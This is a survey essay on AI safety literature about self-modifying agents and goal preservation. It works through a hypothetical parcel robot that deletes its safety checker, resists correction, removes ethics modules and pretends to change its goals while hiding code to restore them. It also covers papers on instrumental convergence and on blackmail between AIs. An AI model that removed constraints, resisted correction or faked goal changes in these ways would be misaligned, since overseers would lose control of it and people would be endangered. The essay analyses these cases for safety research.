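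The biology is less reassuring about relations between machines and people. In the standard model of kin selection, a gene for helping spreads when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper. Siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for helping them spreads when the benefit is more than twice the loss. If robots evolved by being copied, the same rule would give full weight to an exact copy and none to a pedestrian. Omohundro also thought cooperation was possible. He wanted designers to study how people cooperate and then build a society of intelligent systems that penalizes members that don't cooperate.

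### The charge of the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy

In Omohundro's example, a chess robot robs people at cash machines to pay for better chess. Allen and Wallach call this an instance of Yudkowsky's Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, the mistake of inferring that a machine will do something because it can. The charge as stated is wrong because Omohundro gives the robot a motive. The money helps it win, and nothing in its goals counts against robbery. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had themselves relied on Omohundro's reasoning about stable goals.

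Allen and Wallach make a better point when they doubt that such behaviour would maximise the robot's expected utility. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games and could raise this to 1,050 with stolen money. If there is a 10% chance that the police will catch it and switch it off before it plays again, its expected total if it steals is 0.9 × 1,050 = 945 games, so it does better not to steal. It would behave as Omohundro describes only if the chance of being caught were below about 5%. Omohundro recognises that punishment deters people, and says it usually keeps even human sociopaths within social norms.

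The systems that Allen and Wallach have in mind also lack this motive. Most of their book is about machines that engineers could build soon. They also compare a squirrel with Watson, IBM's question-answering program. Watson doesn't predict what would happen if somebody unplugged it, so it has no reason to resist. Omohundro, however, claims that his drives apply to limited systems almost as strongly as to fully rational ones. He gives the example of simple insects, which avoid predators expertly even though their responses are fixed in advance.

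But insects have those responses because they helped their ancestors survive, whereas nobody selected Watson for avoiding technicians. Fixed responses also fail against unfamiliar obstacles, so a machine would need a plan to remove its checker. Omohundro's motive therefore holds for a capable planner with an open-ended goal, but not for most machines that existed in 2012.

Allen and Wallach concede that careful design is necessary "if we are to have machines we can live with". They expect the dangers to come from elsewhere but don't say where. They want designers to begin with a detailed study of evolution and of the embodied moral agents it has produced. They don't discuss the part of Omohundro's chapter closest to the self-modification objection, his warning that a system whose desires conflict with its safety constraints will look for ways to violate them.

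### Whether the goals are a separate part

In 2013 IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, published a two-part analysis by the legal philosopher John Danaher, who restated Muehlhauser and Helm's case as numbered premises. His "Doomsday Argument" runs as follows:

1. If something vastly more powerful than people has goals that undermine theirs, doom is likely to follow.
2. Any superintelligent AI that people create is likely to be vastly more powerful than they are.
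3. It is likely to have goals that undermine theirs.
4. If there is superintelligent AI, doom is therefore likely to follow.

Danaher finds the first premise relatively uncontroversial. He points out that the second and third assume engineers can build a machine's goals separately from the parts it uses to act, and he suggests this may not be true in practice. He also mentions proposals to confine a superintelligent AI to a "box", where it could answer questions but couldn't directly change the world. Vinge had already argued against confinement in 1993.

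The self-modification objection depends even more on a machine having separate goals, because it assumes there are rules outside those goals. Suppose engineers train a single neural network to drive the parcel robot, using examples of driving that is both quick and careful around pedestrians. The network has no separate planner or checker, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a rule to be outside its goals. Muehlhauser and Helm avoid this difficulty by considering only machines with a utility function.

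Yudkowsky partly concedes the point in his chapter for Eden and colleagues. He calls the division between capability and motive useful but "anthropomorphic", and proposes to talk instead about optimization processes, which are systems that hit small targets in a very large space of possibilities. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict the turns, but you can predict where you'll end up. On this view, you could test what the trained robot is aiming at by changing its circumstances. If it still avoids pedestrians when the streets, vehicles and incentives are new, their safety is part of its target, but if it does so only in familiar streets, it has learned a habit that later versions may lose.

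Allen complains that Yudkowsky says too little about how anyone would build such a machine. Yudkowsky's main advice is to choose the right target and not to assume that a system will work outside its test conditions. Allen compares this to the stockbroker's "buy low, sell high". He notes that Yudkowsky cites nothing more recent than 2004, although other researchers had since proposed quite specific architectures for well-behaved autonomous systems. He also says that the risks may depend on the route to superhuman AI, for example through self-driving cars or military robots, and on whether the machines use explicit, top-down reasoning or implicit, bottom-up processes.

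This is a strong criticism, and it applies to the self-modification objection even though Allen doesn't use it there. A military robot with Arkin's ethical governor has a separate part that it could remove, while a car that learned to drive from examples may have no such part. Anyone who skips ahead to a finished superintelligence misses the stage at which engineers choose between such designs.

Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter, printed earlier in the same volume, does cite some of the newer work that Allen found missing from Yudkowsky's, including four proposals, published between 2005 and 2009, for machines that learn ethics from cases. But Muehlhauser and Helm reject all four together without examining any of the designs, and they illustrate their point with the story of the neural network and the tanks. Allen, who read the same story in Yudkowsky's chapter, remembered hearing it more than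 25 years earlier.

Allen also stresses that engineers work through repeated testing and refinement. In his chapter, Yudkowsky repeats the answer he gave Hibbard, that an AI may behave well only until it is powerful enough to get what it is aiming for in other ways. The parcel robot could pass a thousand days of tests only because it couldn't reach the checker's code, and those tests wouldn't show what it would do with access. Giving it access to a copy of the checker in a simulated town would be a much better test, as long as the robot couldn't tell the simulation from the real town.

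### What Danaher's version leaves out

Danaher next reconstructs the reply that Muehlhauser and Helm want to defeat. They describe it as programming an AI to "want what we want", but Danaher thinks "we" is too ambiguous, since many people have violent or self-destructive goals. In his version, programmers could give the AI the best available moral goals or rules without much difficulty (premise 5*), and an AI with those goals or rules would not be unfriendly (premise 6*).

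In the second part, Danaher treats Muehlhauser and Helm's examples of moral theories gone wrong as an attack on premise 6*, and their doubts about learning from cases as an attack on premise 5*. The last of the six problems he lists with rule-based ethics concerns rules outside the machine's goals. He summarizes it by saying that the AI would exploit loopholes in these rules as a lawyer does, but to a greater degree. He doesn't mention that it might delete the rules or build other machines without them.

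This omission weakens the objection. Designers could make some progress against loopholes by drafting better rules, but even a perfectly drafted rule is useless once the machine has deleted it. The two problems also affect different premises. A machine that exploits a loophole is still following its rules, so it casts doubt on 6*, the claim that following them makes an AI safe. A machine that deletes its rules casts doubt on 5*, because the programmers have failed to make it follow them for long.

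*Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, a 2015 case by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper for an American student ethics competition, is similarly selective. It retells Muehlhauser and Helm's examples of machines that maximise pleasure or minimise suffering but leaves out the passage about rules, though it does suggest that a superintelligent machine could outsmart its "human nannies".

Danaher has doubts about several steps. He says he doesn't know enough about programming to judge whether a superintelligent machine would take its instructions literally. He also passes on a criticism from the blogger Alexander Kruel, who thought institutes devoted to AI risk ignore how people actually develop AI. Developers would presumably stop work on a system that followed its rules in absurd ways. Kruel's point is strongest if machines improve slowly enough for the absurdities to show up while they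 are still harmless. If the absurdities appear only after the machine has become powerful, Yudkowsky's argument about testing also applies.

Yudkowsky's chapter also discusses computers that follow instructions literally. Programmers joke about an instruction called DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), which would make a computer carry out their intentions instead of their code. Yudkowsky says no machine has this ability automatically, so somebody would have to write it. A bad definition could lead to the same result as in his 2001 conversation, where the AI offers to rewire its programmer's brain.

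One fault Muehlhauser and Helm find in rules is that a machine may face a choice in which every option breaks a rule. This does not worry Danaher. He thinks the machine might freeze, like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay. If it did act, he would see nothing wrong with either choice, because he believes a true moral dilemma has no right answer. But freezing can also do harm, as when a parcel robot stops on a railway crossing and endangers the passengers of the next train.

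Danaher's most general question is about standards of proof. Philosophers often reject a theory because it gives the wrong answer in one far-fetched case, and Danaher thinks people who warn of doom argue similarly when they demand that disaster be ruled out in every physically possible world. He offers a possible defence, that a vastly powerful AI might eventually be able to bring about any such world, but he leaves the question open. The defence doesn't need such a strong claim. A machine that maximises something looks for the outcomes that score highest, so designers have good reason to worry about a strange outcome with a very high score, such as trillions of tiny minds in endless pleasure, and less reason to worry about an equally strange outcome that scores badly.

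### Whether there are true values to find

Vallverdú agrees with Muehlhauser and Helm about the word "superoptimizer" but about little else, and he says he can't accept any of the chapter's ideas about ethics. In his view, every community has its own moral code, and reason can't decide between the starting points of these codes. Designers could compile a minimal set of shared rules, survey common values statistically, or invent a new ethics for machines, but they couldn't discover the true values, because he thinks there are none.

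Muehlhauser and Helm had declined to discuss whether morality has a foundation. They were looking for a theory that would produce a universe people want, and such a theory needn't be true in the sense Vallverdú rejects. If communities disagree as deeply as he says, it will be even harder to specify what people want, which supports the chapter's main conclusion. His criticism is a stronger objection to their hope that different people's values would converge on reflection, though they list the degree of convergence as an open question.

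Vallverdú also says Muehlhauser and Helm overlook the importance of having a body. He argues that a creature's body limits what it can feel and want, so superoptimizers with different bodies and minds will have their own ethics. In the next chapter of the volume, Yampolskiy and Fox define minds much more broadly, counting any agent that is good enough at achieving goals. They describe minds that control several bodies, a changing number of bodies, or no particular body. But they too warn against assuming that a machine will share human traits. On either view, designers can't expect human values to appear on their own, which is what Muehlhauser and Helm feared.

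Vallverdú adds that people can't decide whether to feel. This helps keep human morality stable, since someone who finds guilt inconvenient can't switch it off. A machine that can redesign itself might be able to. If he is right that bodies shape values, the machine might also change its values by accident. Suppose the parcel robot replaced its wheels with rotors, no longer met pedestrians at street level, and gradually stopped responding to them. A robot that cared about pedestrians would have reason to predict this before rebuilding itself, just as it would check an edit to its code.

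### Whether such a machine will ever exist

Omohundro's chapter opens by forecasting that machines with the computing power of a human brain will be cheap within a few decades if present trends continue. Allen and Wallach answer that nobody knows how much computing power a brain has. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but its genome encodes at least 80 potassium channels, 90 channels that respond to neurotransmitters, and up to 1,000 receptors of uncertain function. They add that intelligence depends on how the parts are arranged, so adding more parts won't produce it. They write that Watson can do many things no squirrel can, but that the same is true of a tractor.

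This is a good objection to forecasts based on hardware alone. It does little to weaken the argument about rules, which is about what a capable machine would do whenever somebody builds one. Muehlhauser and Helm define their superoptimizer by what it can achieve and say only that an intelligence explosion might come in the next century.

*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord 2011), an abstract for the planned volume, compared believers in the Singularity to fideists, who accept a religious claim without rational or empirical support. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, and his co-author wrote the full chapter with Paul Bello of the US Office of Naval Research. It examines an argument that I. J. Good suggested and the philosopher David Chalmers refined. The argument is that people will create human-level AI, which will create something more intelligent,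 which will in turn create superintelligence. The three accept the logic and ask how well supported the premises are, using a scale that rises from "counterbalanced", where there is no more reason to believe than to disbelieve, through "probable" and "beyond reasonable doubt" to "evident" and "certain".

They focus on the premise that people will create human-level AI. If human minds can compute things that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute, and AI can do only what a Turing machine does, then AI would never reach the human level. Logic and mathematics don't rule out this possibility, so the premise isn't certain. They also think nobody has refuted it beyond reasonable doubt, so they deny that the premise is beyond reasonable doubt.

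They argued that it was not evident from experience either, since in 2012 a toddler could still converse better than any machine. No program could reliably turn a mathematical description of a simple function into code, as beginners do in programming courses. Large language models have since surpassed toddlers in conversation, and they can write code from such descriptions as well as far harder programs.

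Finally, Bringsjord and his co-authors deny that the premises are even probable. They point to the slow progress of AI since Aristotle's work on logic, but concede that this isn't much of an argument. They put more weight on the complaint that believers never explain what greater-than-human intelligence would consist of. They don't accept greater speed as an answer, saying that we wouldn't be very impressed by aliens who played perfect chess by running an algorithm we already know on faster hardware.

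Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute answers the point about Turing machines. He says most cognitive scientists think of intelligence as a collection of algorithms, and by the Church–Turing thesis a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. He compares the opposing view to the old belief that humans are separate from the animal kingdom. The Church–Turing thesis alone doesn't show that minds are algorithmic, so his reply rests on the opinion of cognitive scientists, which he admits is not unanimous. Their opinion may be enough to make the premise probable. He doesn't answer the complaint about greater intelligence.

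Vinge writes that if a program could pass a demanding version of the Turing Test, in which a machine has to converse as well as a person, running it much faster would give what he had called "weak superhumanity" in 1993. He expected real superhuman intelligence to involve much more than speed. The self-modification objection applies even to the weak kind. A parcel robot that could plan only as well as its technician, but a thousand times as fast, would have nearly three years of thinking time each day to find a way around its checker.

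Vinge also thought that Bringsjord and his co-authors were wrong to use proof as their standard, because it is rarely available for future technology. He recommended preparing for several scenarios and watching for signs of each. He suggested that the programming task they had set might already be possible with 2012 computers.

Vinge's approach fits the way people deal with other risks. A premise that isn't "probable" might still have a 40% chance of being true, and a town with a 40% chance of flooding would build a wall. Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors mention such reasoning only in a footnote about Pascal's Wager, and leave it aside. Though sceptical, they still cared about safe machines. Muehlhauser and Helm support their claim that a machine's goals must be explicit to be safe by citing a 2005 paper that Bringsjord and Bello wrote with Konstantine Arkoudas, and Bringsjord later proposed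 his own engineering approach to keeping robots ethical.

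## 2014 to 2026: later answers, and tests of the premises

Selmer Bringsjord wanted to put a robot's ethics where none of its other software could bypass it. With Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, a colleague at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, he proposed an "ethical substrate", a layer of the operating system between the robot's sensors and motors and all its higher-level programs. In the design described in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2015), every planned action must pass through this layer. Ideally, every change to the robot's software would too, so the proposal bears directly on the self-modification objection.

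### Ethics in the operating system

They introduce the idea with a story set in 2084. A company installs an empathy module in its hospital robots, and one of them nurses a dying man whose six-year-old daughter will probably end up on the streets. The robot comes across an old television drama about a chemistry teacher with cancer who makes illegal drugs to support his family. The module decides this is the right thing to do. The robot has a few simple safety rules, such as one against firing a loaded gun at somebody, but none covers this case.

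Checking each program separately wouldn't prevent this. In a small demonstration, the empathy module obliges the robot to look after the patient's needs, and another program records that the patient needs money. The robot also has the information that it must have money before it can give any, that selling drugs is its only way to get some, and that selling drugs is illegal. Its designers have forbidden illegal acts. No single program contains a contradiction, but a standard theorem prover finds one once the substrate combines the programs' information and requirements. The substrate could then reject the new module or look for the smallest set of changes that removes the contradiction.

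If the parcel robot had such a substrate, its planner would need the substrate's approval to delete the checker, and the substrate would refuse. The substrate would also handle indirect methods better than the one-metre rule does, because it checks whether a plan leads to something forbidden. A plan to order a second robot with no checker might fail that test. But the substrate would have to predict the results about as well as the planner does, which is the difficulty Bostrom and Yudkowsky had raised about checkers in general. It also relies on a description of what each program does. A planner that wrote both a new module and its description could leave out of the description whatever would cause a contradiction.

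Govindarajulu and Bringsjord worry that people might remove a robot's ethics program. Their examples are hospital IT staff who find the program inconvenient and terrorists who steal a military robot. They compare such programs to the speed limiters in cars, which owners can learn to disable from the internet. They don't consider a robot that has its own reason to disable the substrate.

The system they built fell short of the proposal because they had no access to the operating systems of medical or military robots. Their ethical reasoner ran above the operating system, and was consulted only when the robot believed a situation was ethically charged. A capable planner that did better without the reasoner could avoid forming that belief.

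*Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a set of 2019 lecture slides by Bringsjord and Giancola, includes a formal account in which the substrate is a part of the robot that nobody can remove or modify. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that can't reach its own operating system, but the objection denies that it holds for a machine able to rewrite itself.

The slides also analyse akrasia, or weakness of will. An akratic robot believes it ought to do one thing, does something incompatible because it desires to, and later believes it should have done the first thing. The parcel robot isn't akratic when it deletes its checker, because its planner never believed that it ought to keep away from pedestrians.

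*Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* proposes a different kind of protection. A central authority would issue ethics modules for particular activities, such as driving, giving tax advice or carrying a gun, and a robot without the module for an activity couldn't do it. If the parcel robot deleted only its traffic module, it could no longer drive, and its deliveries would fall from 80 a day to none. To reach 100, it would also have to defeat the lock that ties driving to the module. If a failed attempt would leave it unable to drive, it would try only if it thought its chance of success was above 80%. The lock is therefore useful against a robot of moderate ability, but it is another external constraint.

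### Narrower aims

Other writers expected less of machine ethics. In *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014), Miles Brundage accepted that it may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations, but argued that the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world prevent it from guaranteeing such behaviour. He added that even a complete technical solution wouldn't be enough to ensure good results for society. These limits would remain even if no machine ever changed its own rules, so his argument neither depends on the self-modification objection nor answers it.

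Stephen Cave, Rune Nyrup, Karina Vold and Adrian Weller thought there were good reasons to pursue machine ethics, but in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2019) they listed risks that researchers in the field should study. The risk closest to the objection is that an ethical machine might fail or somebody might turn it into an unethical one. Another is that people who leave moral decisions to machines might become worse at making their own. Like Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, they were more concerned with faults and misuse than with a machine that has a motive to change itself.

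In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), Louise Dennis, a computer scientist who works on machine ethics, replied to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, who had argued that a fully autonomous AI would be able to change its goals and would use its values to decide how. Dennis pointed out that AI researchers don't agree on what a goal is. In AI planning, a goal is usually a state that the system either reaches or doesn't, so the famous paperclip maximiser would stop when it had enough paperclips.

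Dennis also mentions systems that prefer any action satisfying some logical condition to any action that doesn't, however large the reward. The parcel robot could rank every plan that keeps everyone safe above every plan that doesn't, and compare deliveries only among plans of equal safety. No number of extra parcels could then make up for an injury. If the robot judged edits to its code by the same ranking, it would refuse to delete the ranking, since versions without it would hurt people. This puts an ethical rule inside the goal system without requiring anyone to decide how many parcels an injury is worth.

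But Dennis observes that AI researchers generally use values to constrain how a system pursues its goals. Arkin's ethical governor is one example, and a later design by Dennis and others can also make the planner consider more options. Other researchers have had an agent learn one reward function for its goal and another for ethical constraints, and then mediate between them. Dennis leaves open whether designers can make the values in such systems immutable. The objection still applies wherever the planner's goals give the values no weight.

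### Three kinds of self-modifying agent

Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, then at the Australian National University, put Omohundro's claim about goal preservation into mathematical form and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, each action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other sets the utility function or the policy that the agent will use at the next step, where a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. Each step earns a score between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. The agent can make any modification at any time, which is more freedom than a real machine would have. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, define three kinds of agent:

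- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever it edits.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and takes into account that an edited version of itself may act differently.

Suppose the parcel robot scores 0.8 for a day with 80 deliveries, and each day counts for 90% as much as the day before. Delivering 80 parcels a day forever is worth 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 8. The robot could replace its parcel count with a function that gives every day a score of 1. It would finish today's deliveries and stay in the garage from tomorrow on.

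| Kind of agent | Value of keeping the parcel count | Value of the edit | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Might do either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | Keeps the parcel count |

The hedonistic robot edits itself so that it gets the highest score from now on. The ignorant robot sees no difference between making this edit and not making it, because it expects to keep delivering parcels either way. The realistic robot sees that if it made the edit, it would deliver nothing after today.

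Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold in general. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to set its utility to the maximum. At worst, its only remaining goal is then to survive so that it keeps receiving that utility, and it may be hard for people to stop. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may change its goals or damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with the best policy, every policy it later adopts will also be best by its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches.

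Goal preservation therefore depends on the agent anticipating what its modifications will do and judging the results by its current utility function. Ignorant agents don't anticipate the effects, and hedonistic agents judge them by a different utility function.

In 2012 Bill Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky about smiley faces, showed that an agent of this general kind has at least one best policy under which it never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents, which have equally good policies under which they do modify themselves. Everitt and colleagues' own theorem is more useful for safety because it covers every best policy a realistic agent might have, however the agent chooses among them.

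The theorem covers only changes to the agent itself. In one of the paper's examples, an agent plays chess by typing its moves and finds a bug that lets it reset its utility function by typing a command. A realistic agent won't use the command, because its later self would stop trying to win. But if its utility is the reward that the chess program reports, it may still tamper with that program.

A realistic agent's self-modifications are harmless only by the standard of its original utility function, which Everitt and colleagues assume captures what people want. Suppose deleting its checker would raise the realistic parcel robot's score to 1 a day from tomorrow. Deleting the checker is worth 0.8 + (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9.8, and keeping it is worth 8, so the robot deletes it. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because a robot whose checker blocks the best routes doesn't start with the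 best policy, but the scoring method is the same.

An ignorant robot would value the deletion at 8, because it would expect to drive as carefully as before, so it would have no reason to make the deletion. Foreseeing the effects of an edit thus leads a robot both to protect its goals and to remove a constraint that hinders them.

Realistic agents have other drawbacks. If the designers specified the utility function badly, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned more about people's values, the agent will have an incentive to stop learning. Designers may also make an agent act at random occasionally so that it doesn't get stuck with false beliefs about the world. Random actions usually lower the agent's expected score under its current beliefs, so a realistic agent may remove them. A rule that makes a delivery robot try an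 unfamiliar street on one delivery in twenty has nothing to do with ethics, but the robot would delete it for the same reason it deletes the checker.

Dennis's criticism concerns the condition about anticipation. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so an agent may choose an action that changes its utility function while believing that it won't. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows which actions modify it and how, and they name relaxing this assumption as an important next step. But Dennis goes too far in saying that the argument for stable goals depends on a perfect model. A robot that predicts most of the effects of its edits will still reject the harmful changes it foresees, and it has a reason to test the other changes before making them.

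### Whether rules and goals will conflict

The objection also assumes that an ethical rule will hinder the machine's goals. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model that supports this assumption for very capable agents. The model divides the universe into regions, in each of which the agent can take actions that use or produce resources. The agent may be indifferent to how a region ends up. It picks the sequence of actions that leads to the final state it values most.

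In this model, extra resources never reduce what the agent can do, because it can leave them unused. Suppose the parcel robot doesn't care about private gardens. It could use five hours of battery power to install a solar charger in one, and the charger would soon produce more than that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan that yields more resources than it uses a "cheap lunch". They prove that adding one in a region the agent doesn't care about never makes its overall plan worse. If the additional power helps anywhere else, the robot does better by taking over the garden, and a rule protecting gardens would hinder it.

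Hall had expected trade to keep powerful machines on good terms with people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that their agents will trade, but only while trading gains the agents more than taking what they want by force or other means. Trade also doesn't guarantee people's safety if an agent cares about the region where they live, since it may want to rearrange that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that real places aren't as independent of one another as the regions in their model. Their agent also can't edit its own code, because it has none in the model, so the model shows why a machine might want to remove a rule but not how it would do so.

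### When others can see what a machine wants

Later writers mostly discuss goal preservation as part of Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. According to *Instrumental succession*, some readers had objected that Omohundro's words "drive", "want" and "try" implied that machines have desires. Bostrom restated the idea without these words; he argued that certain means would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals. He combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

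In a 2019 paper on these two theses, the mathematician Olle Häggström discussed possible exceptions to them. An AI whose final goal is to be stupid, for instance, can't achieve the goal and remain superintelligent. Few designers would choose such a goal. A year later, Häggström and two co-authors described exceptions that might be common. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, developed Omohundro's point that an agent may gain by changing its goals where others can see them. They think an AI will usually do so only under three conditions:

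1. It expects the change to turn out better by its present utility function.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Those agents can at least partly observe what its utility function is.

They begin with a story about an AI that makes paperclips. Its programmers discover that it has become as intelligent as they are and ask what it can do to calm their fears. If it only promised to look after them, it would break the promise as soon as they could no longer switch it off, and they would probably realise this. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they switch it off. When it later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

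In this story, people get an AI to include their interests in its goals because they can threaten it and check whether it has changed. Goal preservation then works in their favour. But the AI would have made even more paperclips by pretending to change, and it decided against this because it thought it would probably get caught. Miller and colleagues add that an AI might first hide a program that will restore its old goals, and then really change them.

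An AI could also face blackmail. In their simplest case, a villain with a brain scanner threatens to shoot you and destroy everything you value unless you adopt the utility function the villain chooses. Giving in may be the best option by your present values. An AI that expected such threats could change its utility function in advance to count giving in as an enormous loss, and let everyone see the change. Potential blackmailers would then probably leave it alone.

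To do this, the AI needs a definition of blackmail. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents who must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. Refusing to accept less than $80 seems close to blackmail, but asking for $50 doesn't, and neither does a barista's refusal to hand over a $3.95 coffee before the customer pays. An AI whose definition is too broad might count "keep your checker on or we'll scrap you" as blackmail, and so ignore a threat that would have restrained the original parcel robot.

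A series of changes can take an AI far from its original goals, even if each change looks good to the AI when it makes it. Suppose a robot that counts only parcels allies with one that counts only letters, and both agree to give parcels and letters equal weight. A stronger third robot then threatens them with war unless they give up parcels. If they fight, they expect to deliver 100 parcels and 100 letters, which scores 100 under their shared function. If they submit, they expect to deliver 300 letters and no parcels, which scores 150. They therefore submit, and the first robot scores zero by its original count.

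Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could prevent this by accepting only changes that are improvements by every utility function it has ever had. Other agents would then trust its new goals less, because it would still reject any change that was not an improvement by its old ones. They think that many equally powerful AIs, all struggling to survive, might give up nearly all of their original goals. Muehlhauser and Helm had in mind an AI far more powerful than everyone else, which has no such reason to change.

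### Whether reason requires an agent to keep its goals

Some philosophers have asked whether goal preservation follows from rationality. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to study agents whose desires are chosen at random, and finds that rationality biases them towards keeping those desires, as Bostrom had conjectured. This is weaker than a rule that nearly every agent follows. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and argues that the existing accounts don't support the argument. The parcel robot's planner doesn't need such an account, since it just compares expected numbers of parcels. Sharadin's criticism matters more for minds that don't score outcomes in this way.

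Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. By instrumental rationality they mean taking suitable means to one's ends. In one of their examples, as simplified by a critic on the forum LessWrong, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. The next day she no longer wants the wall to be blue, so she stops. Southan and his co-authors argue that she doesn't fail on either day to take a required means to a goal she has that day.

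The argument resembles a common philosophical view of consistency, the "wide-scope" view. Suppose somebody intends to catch a train and believes that this means leaving now, but doesn't intend to leave. On the wide-scope view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains, this person can become consistent by deciding to leave, by giving up the train, or by ceasing to believe that leaving now is necessary. Dropping a goal is therefore one way to become consistent. Critics reply that the three ways don't seem equally rational, since it is odd to change a belief just because it is inconvenient.

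The LessWrong critic answered that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one without pressing it. Southan and his co-authors had anticipated this objection. They reply that she can't have failed to achieve the goal while she still has it, and that afterwards it isn't her goal. But as the critic says, irrationality lies in not taking the necessary means, and Marian can be irrational in this way before she has failed to achieve the goal. This seems right for an agent that plans ahead, because the decision about the button is part of its plan for the wall.

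Other readers thought the argument worked only for agents that don't plan. One of them, Petr, compared two actions that each produce ten paperclips immediately, one of which also gives the agent the goal of making cakes. An agent that considers only the immediate result has no reason to prefer either action, but one that counts all the paperclips it will ever make rejects the action that changes its goals.

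Another comment showed how an agent might lose an ethical value, even one included in its goals, if it doesn't look far enough ahead to see when the value will next matter. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and looks only two steps ahead. It plans to fetch materials and then make paperclips, and killing wouldn't produce more paperclips in those two steps. It can therefore drop its concern about killing during the first step and still follow the best plan it can see.

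A reader also suggested that the paper had rediscovered the theorem about hedonistic agents. Southan replied that the argument isn't about hedonistic or short-sighted agents and doesn't predict what any AI will do. Keeping a goal usually does help an agent achieve it. The claim is only that an agent that abandoned its goal wouldn't be making a mistake about means. Seth Herd objected that something an agent doesn't care about achieving isn't what people normally call a goal. Southan agreed that this point needed more work and was already writing another paper about it.

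For a machine like the parcel robot, the dispute makes little difference, because its program determines how it judges an edit. If it scores the future with its present utility function, it will protect that function whether or not reason requires it to. The paper's criticism applies better to anyone who infers stable goals from intelligence alone. It also doesn't affect the claim about external constraints, because a robot that deletes its checker keeps its goal and pursues it more successfully afterwards.

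The discussion turned to the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Southan thought that someone who believes killing is wrong might have a reason to refuse it, but that the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to hold for agents with no moral beliefs too. A commenter replied that future AIs will probably hold on to their goals as Gandhi does, because people do, current AIs seem to do so a bit already, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. Southan found this plausible, but noted that it depends on what AIs turn out to be like, and Omohundro and Bostrom had hoped to avoid depending on that.
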